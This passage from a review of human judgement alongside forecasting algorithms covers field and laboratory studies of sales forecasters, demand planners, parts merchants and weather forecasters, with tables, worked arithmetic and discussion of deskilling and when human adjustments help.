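A forecast can also be explained by showing its arithmetic. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, used a program that forecasts by adding a general sales level, a yearly pattern, a weekly pattern and holiday effects. For one food product on Memorial Day 2016, a Monday, the level was 72 units. The program subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 for Mondays, then added 43.1 for the holiday, for a forecast of about 70.

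Feddersen recruited people online who worked in sales or management, or were students who hoped to. After he removed duplicates and people who rushed, 230 participants remained. Each reviewed 14-day forecasts for three Walmart products and could change them before approving them. One group saw only the forecasts. A second also saw their components, and a third could edit the components directly, for example by redrawing the yearly pattern.

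| Design | Forecasts adjusted | Error relative to the untouched forecast | Spread of that error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Components shown | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| Components editable | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 |

On average, people's adjustments made the forecasts less accurate in every design. Participants who could edit the components made the fewest adjustments, but theirs were the most damaging. Among the forecasts that people changed, an adjustment increased the error by about 13% on average with editable components, 8% when people saw only the forecast, and 6% when they also saw its components. Four of the five largest adjustments came from the group with editable components, and those participants had made nearly all of their changes by editing a component. Redrawing one line changes the forecast for all 14 days at once, so a small mistake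 can add a lot of error.

The differences in average error were not statistically significant (p = 0.54), so the evidence for the ranking is weak. The extra spread with editable components is clearer.

The experiment also gave people little chance to do well. They knew nothing about the products that the program didn't, and they earned a bonus for improving a forecast but lost nothing for making one worse. Feddersen calls it a worst-case setting. In the study of private information, by contrast, people had relevant knowledge that the algorithm lacked, and learning which features it used helped them add that knowledge. Even in Feddersen's experiment, people improved one product's forecast, which was visibly too low.

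Participants preferred not to know how the program worked. Those who saw only the forecast were the most satisfied, while those with editable components reported understanding the model least. Some participants asked for more time or training. A firm that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably choose the version that shows only the forecast.

### Showing the model's forecast only in some cases

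A firm can also decide which cases people judge and when they see the model's recommendation. In a simulated hiring task that Stanford (2025) describes, people who received algorithmic recommendations only where they were likely to be uncertain or wrong made the most accurate decisions, ahead of people with an ordinary predictive algorithm and people with no algorithm.

In Agarwal and Moehring's analysis, the best policy instead automates the cases where the AI is confident and passes the uncertain ones to people. These people also see the AI's prediction, though showing it to them adds almost nothing once the confident cases are automated.

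These two policies would teach a seller different things. Under selective advice, she judges every deal and gets help where she tends to go wrong. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which participants' own first predictions were better under selective advice. Under selective automation, she sees only deals that the model rates at around even odds. These are the hardest to learn from because their outcomes are the least predictable, and a recruit might never learn what a hopeless deal looks like.

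Software that gives selective advice must predict where a seller will be wrong, which requires a record of the judgements she made without its help. Many firms lack such a record.

### Asking for the person's own forecast first

A firm can get that record by having people enter their own forecasts before they see the model's, as the sellers did in Bohanec and colleagues' study. This also makes it harder to accept the model's forecast passively, and it fits the tentative result from the logic puzzles that trying a problem first protects learning.

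The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. In three studies by Yaniv (2012), people made estimates with the help of other people's opinions. Participants with no prior view were more accurate because they weighed the opinions without bias, while those with a prior view stuck to it. Participants with no prior view were also less confident and did not realise they had an advantage. The advice in these studies came from people, so the effect could be weaker or stronger with a model's forecast. But a seller who commits to 70% may well be slower to accept a justified 35% than one who has not yet made up her mind.

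Experiments on people working with AI have often had them decide alone before seeing the AI's output. This was the case for 114 of the 370 results that Berger and colleagues coded, while in 236 people saw the output as they decided. The published comparisons concern feedback and explanations, so they don't show which approach works better.

Asking for a forecast first may therefore protect learning but somewhat reduce accuracy. A firm could avoid part of that loss by not letting the first forecast decide the final one. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is a well-documented way to outperform both. A fixed formula would still waste the planner's knowledge of promotions, for the same reason that her own averaging does. It might be better to record her forecast, show her the model's, and then let her change the model's forecast only to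 account for information the model lacks. Her first forecast would serve as practice and as a measure of her unaided skill. This combines designs that researchers have studied separately, so it would need its own test.

Forecasting unaided also takes time. A seller with 40 open deals who spends three minutes on each needs two hours a month. A planner with 500 products who spends two minutes on each needs nearly 17 hours, which few firms would pay for. She could instead forecast 50 products a month, chosen at random so that she doesn't pick the ones she knows best. This would take less than two hours a month and give 600 unaided forecasts a year, enough for a useful report on her bias.

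It is much less certain that so little practice would preserve her skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's delegation model, a person who always delegates 90% of her tasks ends up with about 5% of full skill at the paper's default rate of forgetting, and about 36% if forgetting is ten times slower. A firm that relies on a monthly sample should therefore check whether the unaided forecasts in it are getting worse.

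## Studies of sales forecasters and demand planners at work

Studies inside companies mostly show how well people forecast when using a model. In sales, models have usually predicted wins better than sellers did, and one sales team became much more accurate after seeing a model's output. There is much less evidence that anybody's unaided judgement improved. People added value where they had information that the software lacked, and one trial estimated the monetary value of that information.

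### Sellers' ratings and a model's scores

Yan and colleagues compared human-set and algorithmic scores at the technology company where many sellers manipulated their ratings. Their model estimated the chance that a deal would close within two weeks. They tested it in the third quarter of 2013, before any seller had seen its scores, and again in the fourth quarter, when sales teams received a weekly report.

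The scores were compared by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deal that closed scored higher than a randomly chosen deal that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| AUC | Sellers, before release | Model, before release | Sellers, after release | Model, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging markets, hardware | 0.608 | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.729 |
| Emerging markets, software | 0.586 | 0.701 | 0.618 | 0.715 |
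| Mature markets, hardware | 0.665 | 0.741 | 0.689 | 0.751 |
| Mature markets, software | 0.649 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.749 |

The model ranked deals better than the sellers did everywhere, but this comparison may make the sellers' judgement look worse than it was. The AUC pools ratings from many people, who may use the scale differently. Suppose a cautious seller gives her good deal 60% and her bad deal 30%, while an optimistic colleague gives his good deal 90% and his bad deal 65%. Each ranks their own deals perfectly, but his bad deal outranks her good one, so their combined AUC is only 0.75. Yan and colleagues observe that sellers differ in what they expect from similar deals, and deliberate distortion would lower the AUC further.

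The model also drew on the sellers' own judgement. One of its main inputs was how often and how recently a seller had opened or updated a deal's record, because sellers tend to concentrate on a few deals shortly before they win them. A seller who underrates a deal to keep colleagues away still works on it, so her activity can reveal her real judgement. This input could become less informative if sellers start opening records because the deals have high scores, since that activity would raise the scores further.

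Sellers in emerging markets ranked deals less well than sellers in mature ones, which Yan and colleagues attributed to younger sales teams. The model also did worse in emerging markets, so the deals there were probably harder to predict. But before the release, the average gap between sellers and the model was larger in emerging markets (0.11 against 0.08), which fits the idea that experience improves judgement. Yan and colleagues designed the weekly scores especially for newcomers who needed help choosing what to work on. Newcomers also have the most to learn, and in Bauer and colleagues' simulated market, beginners learned more slowly with a model than without one.

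After the release, the sellers' AUC rose by between 0.020 and 0.032. Each row of the table covers at least 100,000 deals, so chance probably doesn't explain the rise. But the model's AUC also rose, by between 0.010 and 0.022, so the fourth quarter may have been easier to predict, or the scores may have influenced which deals closed. Subtracting the model's gain from the sellers' leaves about 0.01 on average. This remainder could come from learning, from copying the model's scores, or from more honest ratings, since a seller who underrates a deal can now be checked against the model's score. The company's software logged when sellers browsed and updated their deals, so the firm could perhaps have separated ratings entered before a seller opened the report from those entered after. Yan and colleagues left the interaction between predictions and sellers' actions for later work.

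A later comparison shows how much the result can depend on the measure. Rezazadeh (2020), in *A Generalized Flow for B2B Sales Predictive Modeling*, installed a model at a global consulting firm whose staff had to enter a win probability for every new deal. Over three months, the model correctly predicted the outcomes of 83% of 846 closed deals, and the sellers 63%. The published error rates imply that the firm won about 70% of these deals, so predicting a win every time would also have beaten the sellers. The sellers' main mistake was to predict losses on deals they went on to win, and they correctly predicted only 59% of their wins. Some of this pessimism may have been tactical, as it was at Yan and colleagues' company.

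When Rezazadeh weighted each deal by its value, the sellers' accuracy was 77% and the model's 75%. The sellers therefore did relatively better on large deals, which they have more reason to study and may know things about that aren't in the database. A few big contracts could have produced this result, though. On older deals held back for testing, the model's value-weighted accuracy had been 90% and the sellers' 74%. That test probably overstated the model's accuracy, because its inputs included past win rates for each seller and customer, which Rezazadeh seems to have calculated from all the deals before splitting off the test set.

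### Why sellers reject recommendations

Salespeople can't learn much from recommendations they dismiss. *Doubting the Machine, Trusting the Human?* (2026), a conference paper from Copenhagen Business School, combines a European dataset, an American dataset and a large experiment to study how salespeople respond to recommendations on leads, the possible customers a firm has yet to pursue. Salespeople were more willing to trust recommendations from humans, even when these were less accurate. They trusted AI recommendations only when these were highly accurate and came with an explanation.

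This differs from the experiments by Logg and colleagues, in which lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. Professional sellers have more reason to trust their own expertise. Their scepticism may also be partly justified, because the AI's advantage over people and simpler models in the Copenhagen datasets varied with the context.

Marketers and salespeople also judged leads differently, with marketers giving priority to cues about content and salespeople looking at cues about the process. The researchers think this mismatch partly explains why salespeople seldom adopt recommendations from either marketers or AI. But a recommendation based on signals a seller ignores may be the most useful kind for learning, since it could teach her a cue she doesn't use. A score alone won't do this, because it doesn't show her which signal she missed, but an explanation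 might.

A seller who rejects the AI's advice at least stays in practice. But if she holds software to a stricter standard than colleagues, she will sometimes learn from a colleague when the software's advice was better.

### Sixteen months of forecasts with explanations

Bohanec and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of explanations in a working sales team, at a single company. The company's existing sales database had little predictive value, so the team chose 22 characteristics of a deal for the company to start recording, such as the contact's authority at the client and whether there were competitors. The resulting data covered 448 past deals, 51% of which the company had won.

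The researchers trained several kinds of model on 80% of the deals and tested them on the rest, repeating this 30 times with different splits. On average, a random forest was right 78.2% of the time and naive Bayes, a much simpler method that is easier to interpret, 77.7%. With about 90 deals in each test, that difference is negligible.

The team chose the random forest and added explanations. The software varies the characteristics of a deal, one at a time or in groups, and records how the prediction changes. A bar chart shows the seller how strongly each characteristic pushes the forecast towards a win or a loss. The seller can also test changes to the deal. In the paper's made-up example, assigning a different seller raises the predicted chance of success from 49% to 85%.

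Bohanec and colleagues state that such a chart describes the model and does not establish what causes a sale. The second seller in the example may have had easier customers. The sales team could therefore draw a false lesson from an accurate model, as the doctor did in the simulation by Nyberg and colleagues. The company also used the tool to plan how to win new customers, which depends on what causes a sale, and that analysis used only 158 past deals.

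The monthly routine ran from March 2016 to June 2017. At the start of each month, managers and sellers predicted which deals they would close that month. An external consultant, who was one of the researchers, ran the model and used its output and explanations to make his own predictions. He sent these back with an explanation for every deal, and the sellers could then revise their forecasts.

The paper gives exact figures for March 2017, when the sellers' first forecasts were 17% correct, the consultant's 43% and the sellers' revised forecasts 65%. The revised forecasts also beat the consultant's in most months, particularly towards the end, once the sellers had come to accept the model.

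The sellers beat the consultant because they had information the model lacked. The model predicted whether a company would eventually win a deal, but the monthly forecast also depended on when the deal closed. Many deals slipped into a later month, which the model could not predict. When the model's predictions and explanations conflicted with the sellers' forecasts, the sellers could often identify the deals that would slip.

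### Whether those sellers learned

Bohanec and colleagues conclude that the sellers went through double-loop learning, Argyris and Schön's term for revising the beliefs that led to an error rather than just correcting the error. Their evidence is that revised forecasts were more accurate than first forecasts.

But only the first forecasts are evidence of unaided skill, because the sellers had help with the revised ones. If the sellers' beliefs were changing, their first forecasts should have become more accurate from month to month, and the gap between first and revised forecasts should have narrowed.

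The published account gives little sign of this. In March 2017, the thirteenth of the sixteen months, 83% of the first forecasts were still wrong. That month was picked as an example and may be unusual, but Bohanec and colleagues also report that a large share of deals slipped every month, which they attribute to the sellers' excessive optimism at the start of the month. In the laboratory, people usually learned the direction of their bias within a few rounds of feedback. These sellers saw an analysis of their errors every month for over a year and apparently still made the same mistake in their first forecasts.

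The sellers may have known more than their first forecasts suggest. The 17% probably means that about one in six of the deals they forecast for that month closed. Suppose a team lists 18 deals, of which 3 will close. If it then strikes out 13 deals and keeps those 3, it is right about 3 of 5, or 60%. To do this without the model's help on timing, the sellers must already have known which customers were unlikely to sign soon. The first list they showed managers may have been what they hoped to close rather than an honest forecast. Sellers who know they can revise a forecast later also have less reason to be careful with the first one.

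This makes it hard to say how much the model contributed. A manager who asked "are you sure this one will sign by the 31st?" about every deal might have produced much of the same gain. The study had no control group that reviewed its forecasts without a model, so it can't separate the model's effect from that of the review. It also covered only one company, and Salvirt, the lead author's firm, paid for the research. The arrangement may well have been worthwhile, because the company got better forecasts. Showing that it changed how the sellers thought would require evidence that their first forecasts improved over time, preferably compared with another team's.

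### Feedback for 21 product forecasters

Legerstee and Franses had a clearer before-and-after comparison. They studied a large pharmaceutical company where 21 managers, each in a different country, forecast monthly sales of individual products. A statistical program produced a forecast for each product, and the manager could change it. Part of the managers' bonuses depended on accuracy.

These managers had a known problem. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, had analysed pharmaceutical forecasts from 35 countries and found that the experts were at best as accurate as the model and more often worse, because they gave their own contribution too much weight. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a single product in a single form, such as a pack of 20 tablets.)

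Around September 2007, the company invited the managers to its headquarters and showed them how they had been adjusting the forecasts and how accurate they had been. It also explained how the statistical program worked. Legerstee and Franses compared 8,411 forecasts from the year up to the meeting with 1,941 from the three months after it.

| | Before | After | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
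| Model forecasts left unchanged | 0.3% | 1.6% | under 0.001 |
| Model forecasts raised | 57.1% | 53.6% | 0.003 |
| Average size of adjustment, relative to the model's forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% | 0.008 |
| Forecasts that the adjustment made worse | 50.2% | 48.3% | 0.069 |
| Manager's error minus model's error, in units sold | +9.7 | −69.9 | 0.066 |
| The same, as a share of actual sales | +1.8% | +0.2% | 0.289 |

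The managers clearly changed how they adjusted forecasts, but not by much, and they still altered more than 98% of them. The average adjustment shrank relative to the size of the forecast but stayed at about 940 units in absolute terms. Part of the change came from fewer extreme adjustments, as managers at least doubled the model's forecast in 2.6% of cases before the meeting and 1.6% after it.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion that accuracy "improved substantially" implies. None of the three accuracy results in the table is significant at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test, and the tests treat every forecast as independent, although each manager made hundreds of them. Thirteen of the 21 managers improved their relative accuracy. If feedback had no effect and each manager had an even chance of improving, 13 or more would improve about 19% of the time.

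The managers who cut the relative size of their adjustments the most also improved the most compared with the model. In a regression across the 21 managers, cutting the average adjustment by 10 percentage points went with an improvement in relative error of nearly 10 points, holding the other changes fixed. Some of this is arithmetic, because a manager who stops adjusting altogether matches the model exactly. A manager who had been doing worse than the model could therefore improve just by deferring to it, without learning anything about her market.

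Among managers who changed the average size of their adjustments by the same amount, those whose adjustments became more varied improved more. Legerstee and Franses take this to mean that these managers got better at choosing when to intervene. With only 21 data points, the evidence is suggestive at most. Forecasters working with a model need this skill, but a withdrawal test would not detect it, because it consists of knowing when the model is wrong.

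The study has no control group, and the "after" period covers only the last three months of a year, when demand for medicines may differ from the rest of the year. The managers received all the feedback at one meeting, so it is unclear which part worked. It is also unclear whether the effect lasted, because the company changed hands in 2008 and many of the managers left.

The managers' habits before the meeting were fairly typical of demand planning. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments typically helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. This difference would explain why forecasts improved as the managers shifted towards downward adjustments after the meeting.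 Planners may raise a forecast for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a sales target or the fear of running out of stock, but they probably lower one only when they have a definite reason.

### Coaching in place of forecasts

Software can also comment on people's work without doing any of it for them. Weingarden (2020), in *Press Release From the Journal of Marketing*, describes how companies have begun to use AI to coach sales agents, which managers used to do. Agents still practise their skills under this coaching, so it should carry less risk of deskilling than a score they can copy.

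Luo, Qin and Fang (2020) tested AI coaches in three randomised field experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*. The first, with 429 agents, compared an AI coach with human managers. Middle-ranked agents gained the most from having the AI instead of a manager, while the weakest and strongest agents gained little. The weakest suffered most from information overload, and the strongest were most averse to the AI.

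When the second experiment restricted how much feedback the AI gave, the bottom-ranked agents performed significantly better. In the third, AI and human coaches together did better than either alone. Luo and colleagues explain that the AI's skill at analysing data and the managers' skill at dealing with people helped both the overloaded and the resistant agents.

These trials measured selling rather than forecasting, and compared the AI with a human coach rather than with no coaching. Still, the result for weak agents is relevant to the design of forecasting software. A recruit who gets a score, a chart of 22 characteristics and what-if buttons may take in less than one who gets a single sentence about her most common mistake. The bias statistic that Balla and Setzer gave to students has the advantage of being similarly simple. The strongest agents' aversion resembles the resistance in the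 Copenhagen study, and suggests that firms will find experienced sellers the hardest to teach through software, whether or not those sellers have much left to learn.

### How reliance changes over time

*Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) examines more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions made over 69 months at a bakery company that introduced an AI forecasting system. Staff soon began to rely on the system's forecasts, and errors fell. When staff overrode the system, errors rose on average.

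This matches the general finding that models forecast better than people. But the bakery's forecasts also drifted downwards over the years, and sales fell with them. Fahse and Schmitt attribute this to the system's aim of reducing forecast error and thereby overproduction.

A simplified example shows how a system can become more accurate while the business shrinks. Suppose customers want 80, 100 or 120 loaves a day with equal probability. The bakery bakes whatever the system forecasts, and the system sets its next forecast to the average of recorded sales. If the bakery bakes 100 loaves, it sells 80 on a slow day and 100 on the others, an average of 93. It then bakes 93 and sells 89 on average, and so on down to 80. At 80 loaves it sells out every day and the recorded forecast error is zero. If it baked 120, it would sell 100 a day on average, but the recorded error would average 20.

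In this example, an employee who raises the forecast from 80 to 120 sells 20 more loaves a day but appears to make the forecast much worse. If the real bakery also measured its errors against recorded sales, its figures may have understated the accuracy of some of the staff's overrides. The example also shows how a tool can distort outcome feedback. When the bread sells out, the forecast looks perfect because nobody records the customers who left without any.

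The bakery's staff quickly came to rely on the tool's judgement over their own, as Huang and Vishnoi's delegation model predicts when a tool outperforms its users. Fahse and Schmitt measured only the combined result, so it is unknown whether the staff's own forecasting then declined.

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Users adjusted the forecasts less as the algorithm improved, and they corrected in the right direction, lowering forecasts that had been too high and raising those that had been too low. But they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the system was labelled "AI", even when its record was identical to a traditional model's. McKinley and colleagues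 think that people expect more of AI and are therefore more disappointed by its errors.

A strong reaction to errors can be costly because much of any error is noise. Suppose a forecast misses by a constant bias b plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. Each month the planner corrects the new forecast by a fraction k of the previous month's miss. Her average squared error is then

σ²(1 + k²) + b²(1 − k)²

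When a planner corrects a forecast by a fraction of last month's miss, she removes some of the bias but adds some of last month's noise. The best fraction is b²/(b² + σ²), where b is the bias and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the bias is half as large as the noise, she should correct a fifth of each miss, which reduces her expected squared error from 1.25σ² to 1.20σ². Correcting half of it raises the error to 1.31σ², which is worse than leaving the forecast alone. The right fraction depends on how persistent the errors are, not on what the software is called, so a planner who corrects more when the software is labelled "AI" is using the wrong fraction in at least one of the two cases.

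The shrinking adjustments at the retailer could also mean that planners had started accepting the algorithm's output without checking it. They would look the same as attentive planners in the data until the algorithm suddenly got worse.

McKinley's co-authors advise firms to train planners to step in only when they know about a special event missing from the system's data, such as a strike at a supplier. This fits the laboratory result that people forecast better when they depart from an algorithm only because of private information.

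### What merchants' knowledge is worth

Two field experiments with sellers of car parts have measured the value of that private information in money. They reached opposite results.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports on a retailer of replacement parts whose software recommended decisions that merchants could override. In the experiment, the overrides significantly reduced profit overall, although the effect varied over a product's life cycle.

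In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied 24 merchants who managed 17,476 products from 96 suppliers for a chain of spare-parts shops. An algorithm set the stock levels, and the merchants could change the demand forecast it used. The researchers found that the merchants' changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

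In the earlier trial, merchants overrode the tool's decisions, whereas in the later one they entered information about demand and the algorithm still calculated the stock. The later arrangement plausibly makes better use of what merchants know, since a merchant may know that a garage chain is opening nearby without being able to calculate how many brake pads each shop should hold. The trials may also have differed in their products, merchants and software, so the comparison can't show that this explains any difference in their results.

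The later trial also measured forecast accuracy, and better accuracy did not necessarily mean more profit, because forecasting too high and forecasting too low cost different amounts. Suppose a shop's customers are equally likely to want one, two or six units of a part in a season, and the shop earns $40 on each unit sold and loses $5 on each one left over. A forecast of two has the smallest average error (1.7 units), and stocking two earns $65 on average. A forecast of six has an average error of 3 units, but stocking six earns $105 on average. Judging merchants or evaluating forecasters' skill by accuracy alone could therefore penalize the adjustments that earn a firm the most.

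An average gain of 4.92% is large for 24 merchants who each had over 700 products and can't have studied every one closely. Much of the gain may come from a few merchants or products. Kesavan and colleagues examined how it varied with a product's profit margin, its life-cycle stage and the size of its supplier, and explained the pattern by merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability to make a useful change.

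The figure measures the value that human knowledge adds to automation, so it describes assisted performance. It would fall if the algorithm incorporated the merchants' knowledge or if the merchants lost it. Merchants presumably learn about parts by handling them, talking to suppliers and finding out why some lines fail to sell, and they may do less of this as the software takes over the routine products. A firm could watch for this loss by leaving a random sample of products to the automation each year and comparing their profit with that of products the merchants can adjust. If the merchants' advantage shrank while the algorithm stayed the same, lost knowledge would be the first explanation to check.

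## Weather forecasters working beside automated guidance

Few companies keep the records that would show whether their forecasters' own knowledge is fading, but weather services have scored their forecasters against automated guidance for decades. Forecasters issue predictions every day, soon find out whether they were right, and cannot affect the weather. US forecasters were long more accurate than individual computer models, but by about 2012 they no longer beat the best combinations of models. The scores don't show whether the forecasters had become worse. The most direct evidence on that question comes from an experiment in Winnipeg that took away most of the guidance.

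### How the guidance works

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air will change over the coming days. Some of its errors recur. For example, its grid may be too coarse to represent a valley where cold air collects on clear nights, so its forecasts for the valley are too warm.

Meteorologists correct such errors statistically. Glahn and Lowry of the US National Weather Service named the method model output statistics, or MOS, in 1972, according to Mount Washington Observatory's *KMWN MOS Verification* (2024). They compared past model output with the weather that followed and fitted equations to apply to new output. An invented equation for the valley might be

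overnight low = 0.9 × model's low − 3 + 0.04 × cloud cover in percent

If the model forecasts a low of 10°C, the equation gives 6°C under a clear sky and 10°C under full cloud. MOS can also produce a probability of rain, an algorithmic score much like a deal's win probability.

A simpler method keeps a running estimate of a model's bias and subtracts it from each new forecast. The US Weather Prediction Center, which issues national forecasts, used this version for temperature in 2012, as Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) describe in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*:

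new bias = 0.98 × old bias + 0.02 × latest error

If an unbiased model suddenly starts to run 3 degrees too warm, the correction formula removes 0.06 degrees of the error after one day and takes 34 days to remove half of it. A forecaster who notices the change in the first week can beat the corrected guidance for a while.

### Snellman's warning

Snellman (1977), head of scientific services for the National Weather Service's western region, argued in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* that forecasters were giving up their own judgement. He wrote that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology, and that many did. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was slowly spreading. He also blamed managers, who usually criticised forecasters for departing from the guidance and being wrong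 but seldom praised them for departing from it and being right.

Snellman's evidence of harm was weak. The national centre's pressure forecasts had improved quickly after 1958, when computer models became available in time for forecasters to use them, but stopped improving after 1969. He thought forecasters might have begun to defer to the models, but also that the models had not improved much since 1966. Forecasts for Chicago had got slightly worse over six years before recovering, and he admitted that he needed more information to explain this.

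The western region then ran a programme that gave better evidence. From December 1975, it calculated how much each office's rain probabilities improved on the MOS probabilities, using the Brier score:

improvement = (MOS score − forecasters' score) / MOS score

For instance, if MOS scored 0.16 and the forecasters scored 0.144, the forecasters had improved on MOS by 10%. Using MOS as the baseline made it possible to compare offices in wet places with offices in dry ones. Each week, the region sent every office the results to date and a ranking of the offices.

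Forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking since the guidance became routine in 1972, but it grew again in the first winter of the programme. Snellman reported that the region's rain forecasts that winter were the best it had ever issued. In the later parts of the forecast, which ran to about 40 hours ahead, forecasters improved on the guidance by more than in any earlier year.

This was one winter in one region, and Snellman did not compare it with regions that had no ranking. But if the ranking caused the improvement, forecasters probably hadn't lost their skill. Skill that had eroded over several years would be unlikely to return in four months because of a weekly table. More likely, they had been accepting the guidance passively and started using their own judgement again when somebody was checking. Liu and colleagues' fraction trials raised a similar possibility, since people who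 had lost their AI assistant skipped more problems.

Snellman also showed that an average score can hide what forecasters add. Between March and September 1976, forecasters at seven offices correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud at an airport was lower than 1,000 feet, and MOS predicted 11%. For visibility of less than three miles, the figures were about a third and 13%. The official scoring method rated the two sets of forecasts about equal, although low cloud and poor visibility are the conditions that matter most to pilots. These percentages don't prove that the forecasters were more skilful, because a forecaster can correctly predict more of these occasions by forecasting them more often and raising more false alarms.

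He worried most about emergencies. He wrote that asking forecasters to accept guidance until a critical situation arose was like asking an athlete to perform under pressure without ever practising.

Others thought this division of work could succeed. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) summarises a 2004 forum where one suggestion was that forecasters should become like airline pilots, who let the aircraft fly itself and step in at critical times. The comparison leaves open how forecasters would stay skilled enough to step in.

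The same article distinguishes experience in producing forecasts from experience in diagnosing the weather. It cites Roebber and Bosart (1996) for the idea that forecasters who rely mainly on models and concentrate on learning each new procedure do not improve the way those who study past events do. On this view, someone may work in a forecasting office for twenty years and get very little practice at forecasting.

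### Forecasters' scores against the guidance

*Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) compared the National Weather Service's official forecasts with automated guidance (MOS) at 79 places over four decades. Both improved, and official two-day forecasts became as good as one-day forecasts had been 10 to 20 years earlier.

Novak and colleagues give the most detailed comparison. They used the threat score for rain and the average absolute error for temperature. The threat score is the share of places where at least an inch of rain in a day was both forecast and observed, out of all the places where it was either forecast or observed.

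| Forecast | Period | Automated forecast | Forecasters' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, next day | About 1993–2012 | Two US physical models | 20–40% better |
| Heavy rain, next day | 2008–2012 | European physical model | 5–15% better |
| Heavy rain, next day | 2012 | Bias-corrected blend of models | No clear difference |
| Daily high, 3–7 days ahead | 2007–2012 | MOS available 4 hours after the forecasters' version | 4–5% better |
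| Daily high, 5–7 days ahead | 2012 | Bias-corrected average of many European model runs | Worse |

The main US model's threat score for heavy rain rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. Novak and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' current score. An earlier analysis put the gap at 14 years in 2001, so the forecasters improved about as fast as the model.

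But forecasters at the center could compare several models, including the European one from the mid-2000s, and much of their lead over a single model may have come from this. The blend in the table also drew on several models, and it did as well as the forecasters. This suggests that much of what the forecasters had added came from choosing models well, which software could learn to do.

Forecasters seemed to know when the automated guidance (model output statistics, or MOS) was badly wrong. When they changed its temperature forecast by at least 8°F (4.4°C), they reduced the error by about 15% on average, compared with about 5% for small changes. However, this MOS came from a single US model, so a forecaster who had seen a better model disagree with it could have made the same correction without any special insight into the weather.

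Forecasters have long found it difficult to beat an average of several sets of guidance. In a US college forecasting contest in the 1990s, a simple blend of two model output statistics (MOS) forecasts did better than 97% of the entrants. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics* (Baars and Mass, 2005) compared official US temperature and rain forecasts with such averages, including one that gave more weight to whichever guidance had recently done best. Later reviewers cite the study as evidence that automated forecasts can surpass human ones. Mass (2018) writes that private companies forecast better on average than the National Weather Service from essentially the same physical models, and credits their statistical processing. The companies' staff mostly supervise the system and adjust it when necessary.

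Huntemann and colleagues found similar results for September 2012 to September 2014, when MOS based on the European model nearly matched the official forecasts of daily highs and beat those of overnight lows and rain. The comparison was a little unfair to the forecasters, because they predicted averages for squares 5 km wide while MOS predicted for the weather stations themselves, a difference that matters in mountains. The official rain forecasts still beat those from MOS based on the US model.

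In 2001 the storm prediction centre in Winnipeg, Canada, stopped editing its forecasts for three to five days ahead. Over the previous five years, its meteorologists had reduced the average error of the day-three high by only 0.15 degrees, to 4.01, and had made the forecasts of overnight lows worse. Many of them still believed they could improve the automated forecasts, but for three years nobody accepted an offer to have their changes scored. In autumn 2004 Dave Carlsen, who had the centre's best scores that year, spent ten weeks revising forecasts for five cities as a test.

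Purcell and Carlsen compared his changes with those of a deliberately crude program that never allowed a completely sunny forecast and raised the daytime high whenever it was less than nine degrees above the overnight low.

| | Carlsen | Crude program |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 495 | 748 |
| Changes that improved the forecast | 72% | 76% |
| Reduction in error for cloud | 57% | 54% |
| Reduction in error for temperature | 6% | 18% |
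| Change in error for rain and snow | 7% higher | 1% higher |
| Overall reduction in error | 4% | 9% |

Carlsen's gains came mainly from correcting known biases in cloud and daytime highs, and he said his method would be easy to automate. On rain and snow, where knowledge of meteorology mattered most, only 27 of his 75 changes helped. These results come from one forecaster in one season, and he was forecasting several days ahead, when current observations are of little use to a person.

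Human forecasters have kept a lead over automated guidance in some specialised work. Franklin (2006) found in the *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that the center's official hurricane track forecasts consistently beat the physical models and also beat much of the guidance that averaged them.

### Why a shrinking lead is hard to interpret

Some simple statistics show why the scores can't separate better guidance from weaker forecasters. Suppose the guidance has a typical error of g degrees and the forecaster's own unaided estimate has a typical error of h, and that both are unbiased with independent errors. The best weighted average of the two then has a mean squared error of

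g²h² / (g² + h²)

This is lower than the guidance's own squared error by a share of g²/(g² + h²). The following figures are invented.

| | Guidance error (g) | Forecaster's own error (h) | Error of best average | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 50% |
| Guidance improves, skill stays the same | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 20% |
| Guidance stays the same, skill declines | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 20% |
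| Guidance improves and skill declines | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 6% |

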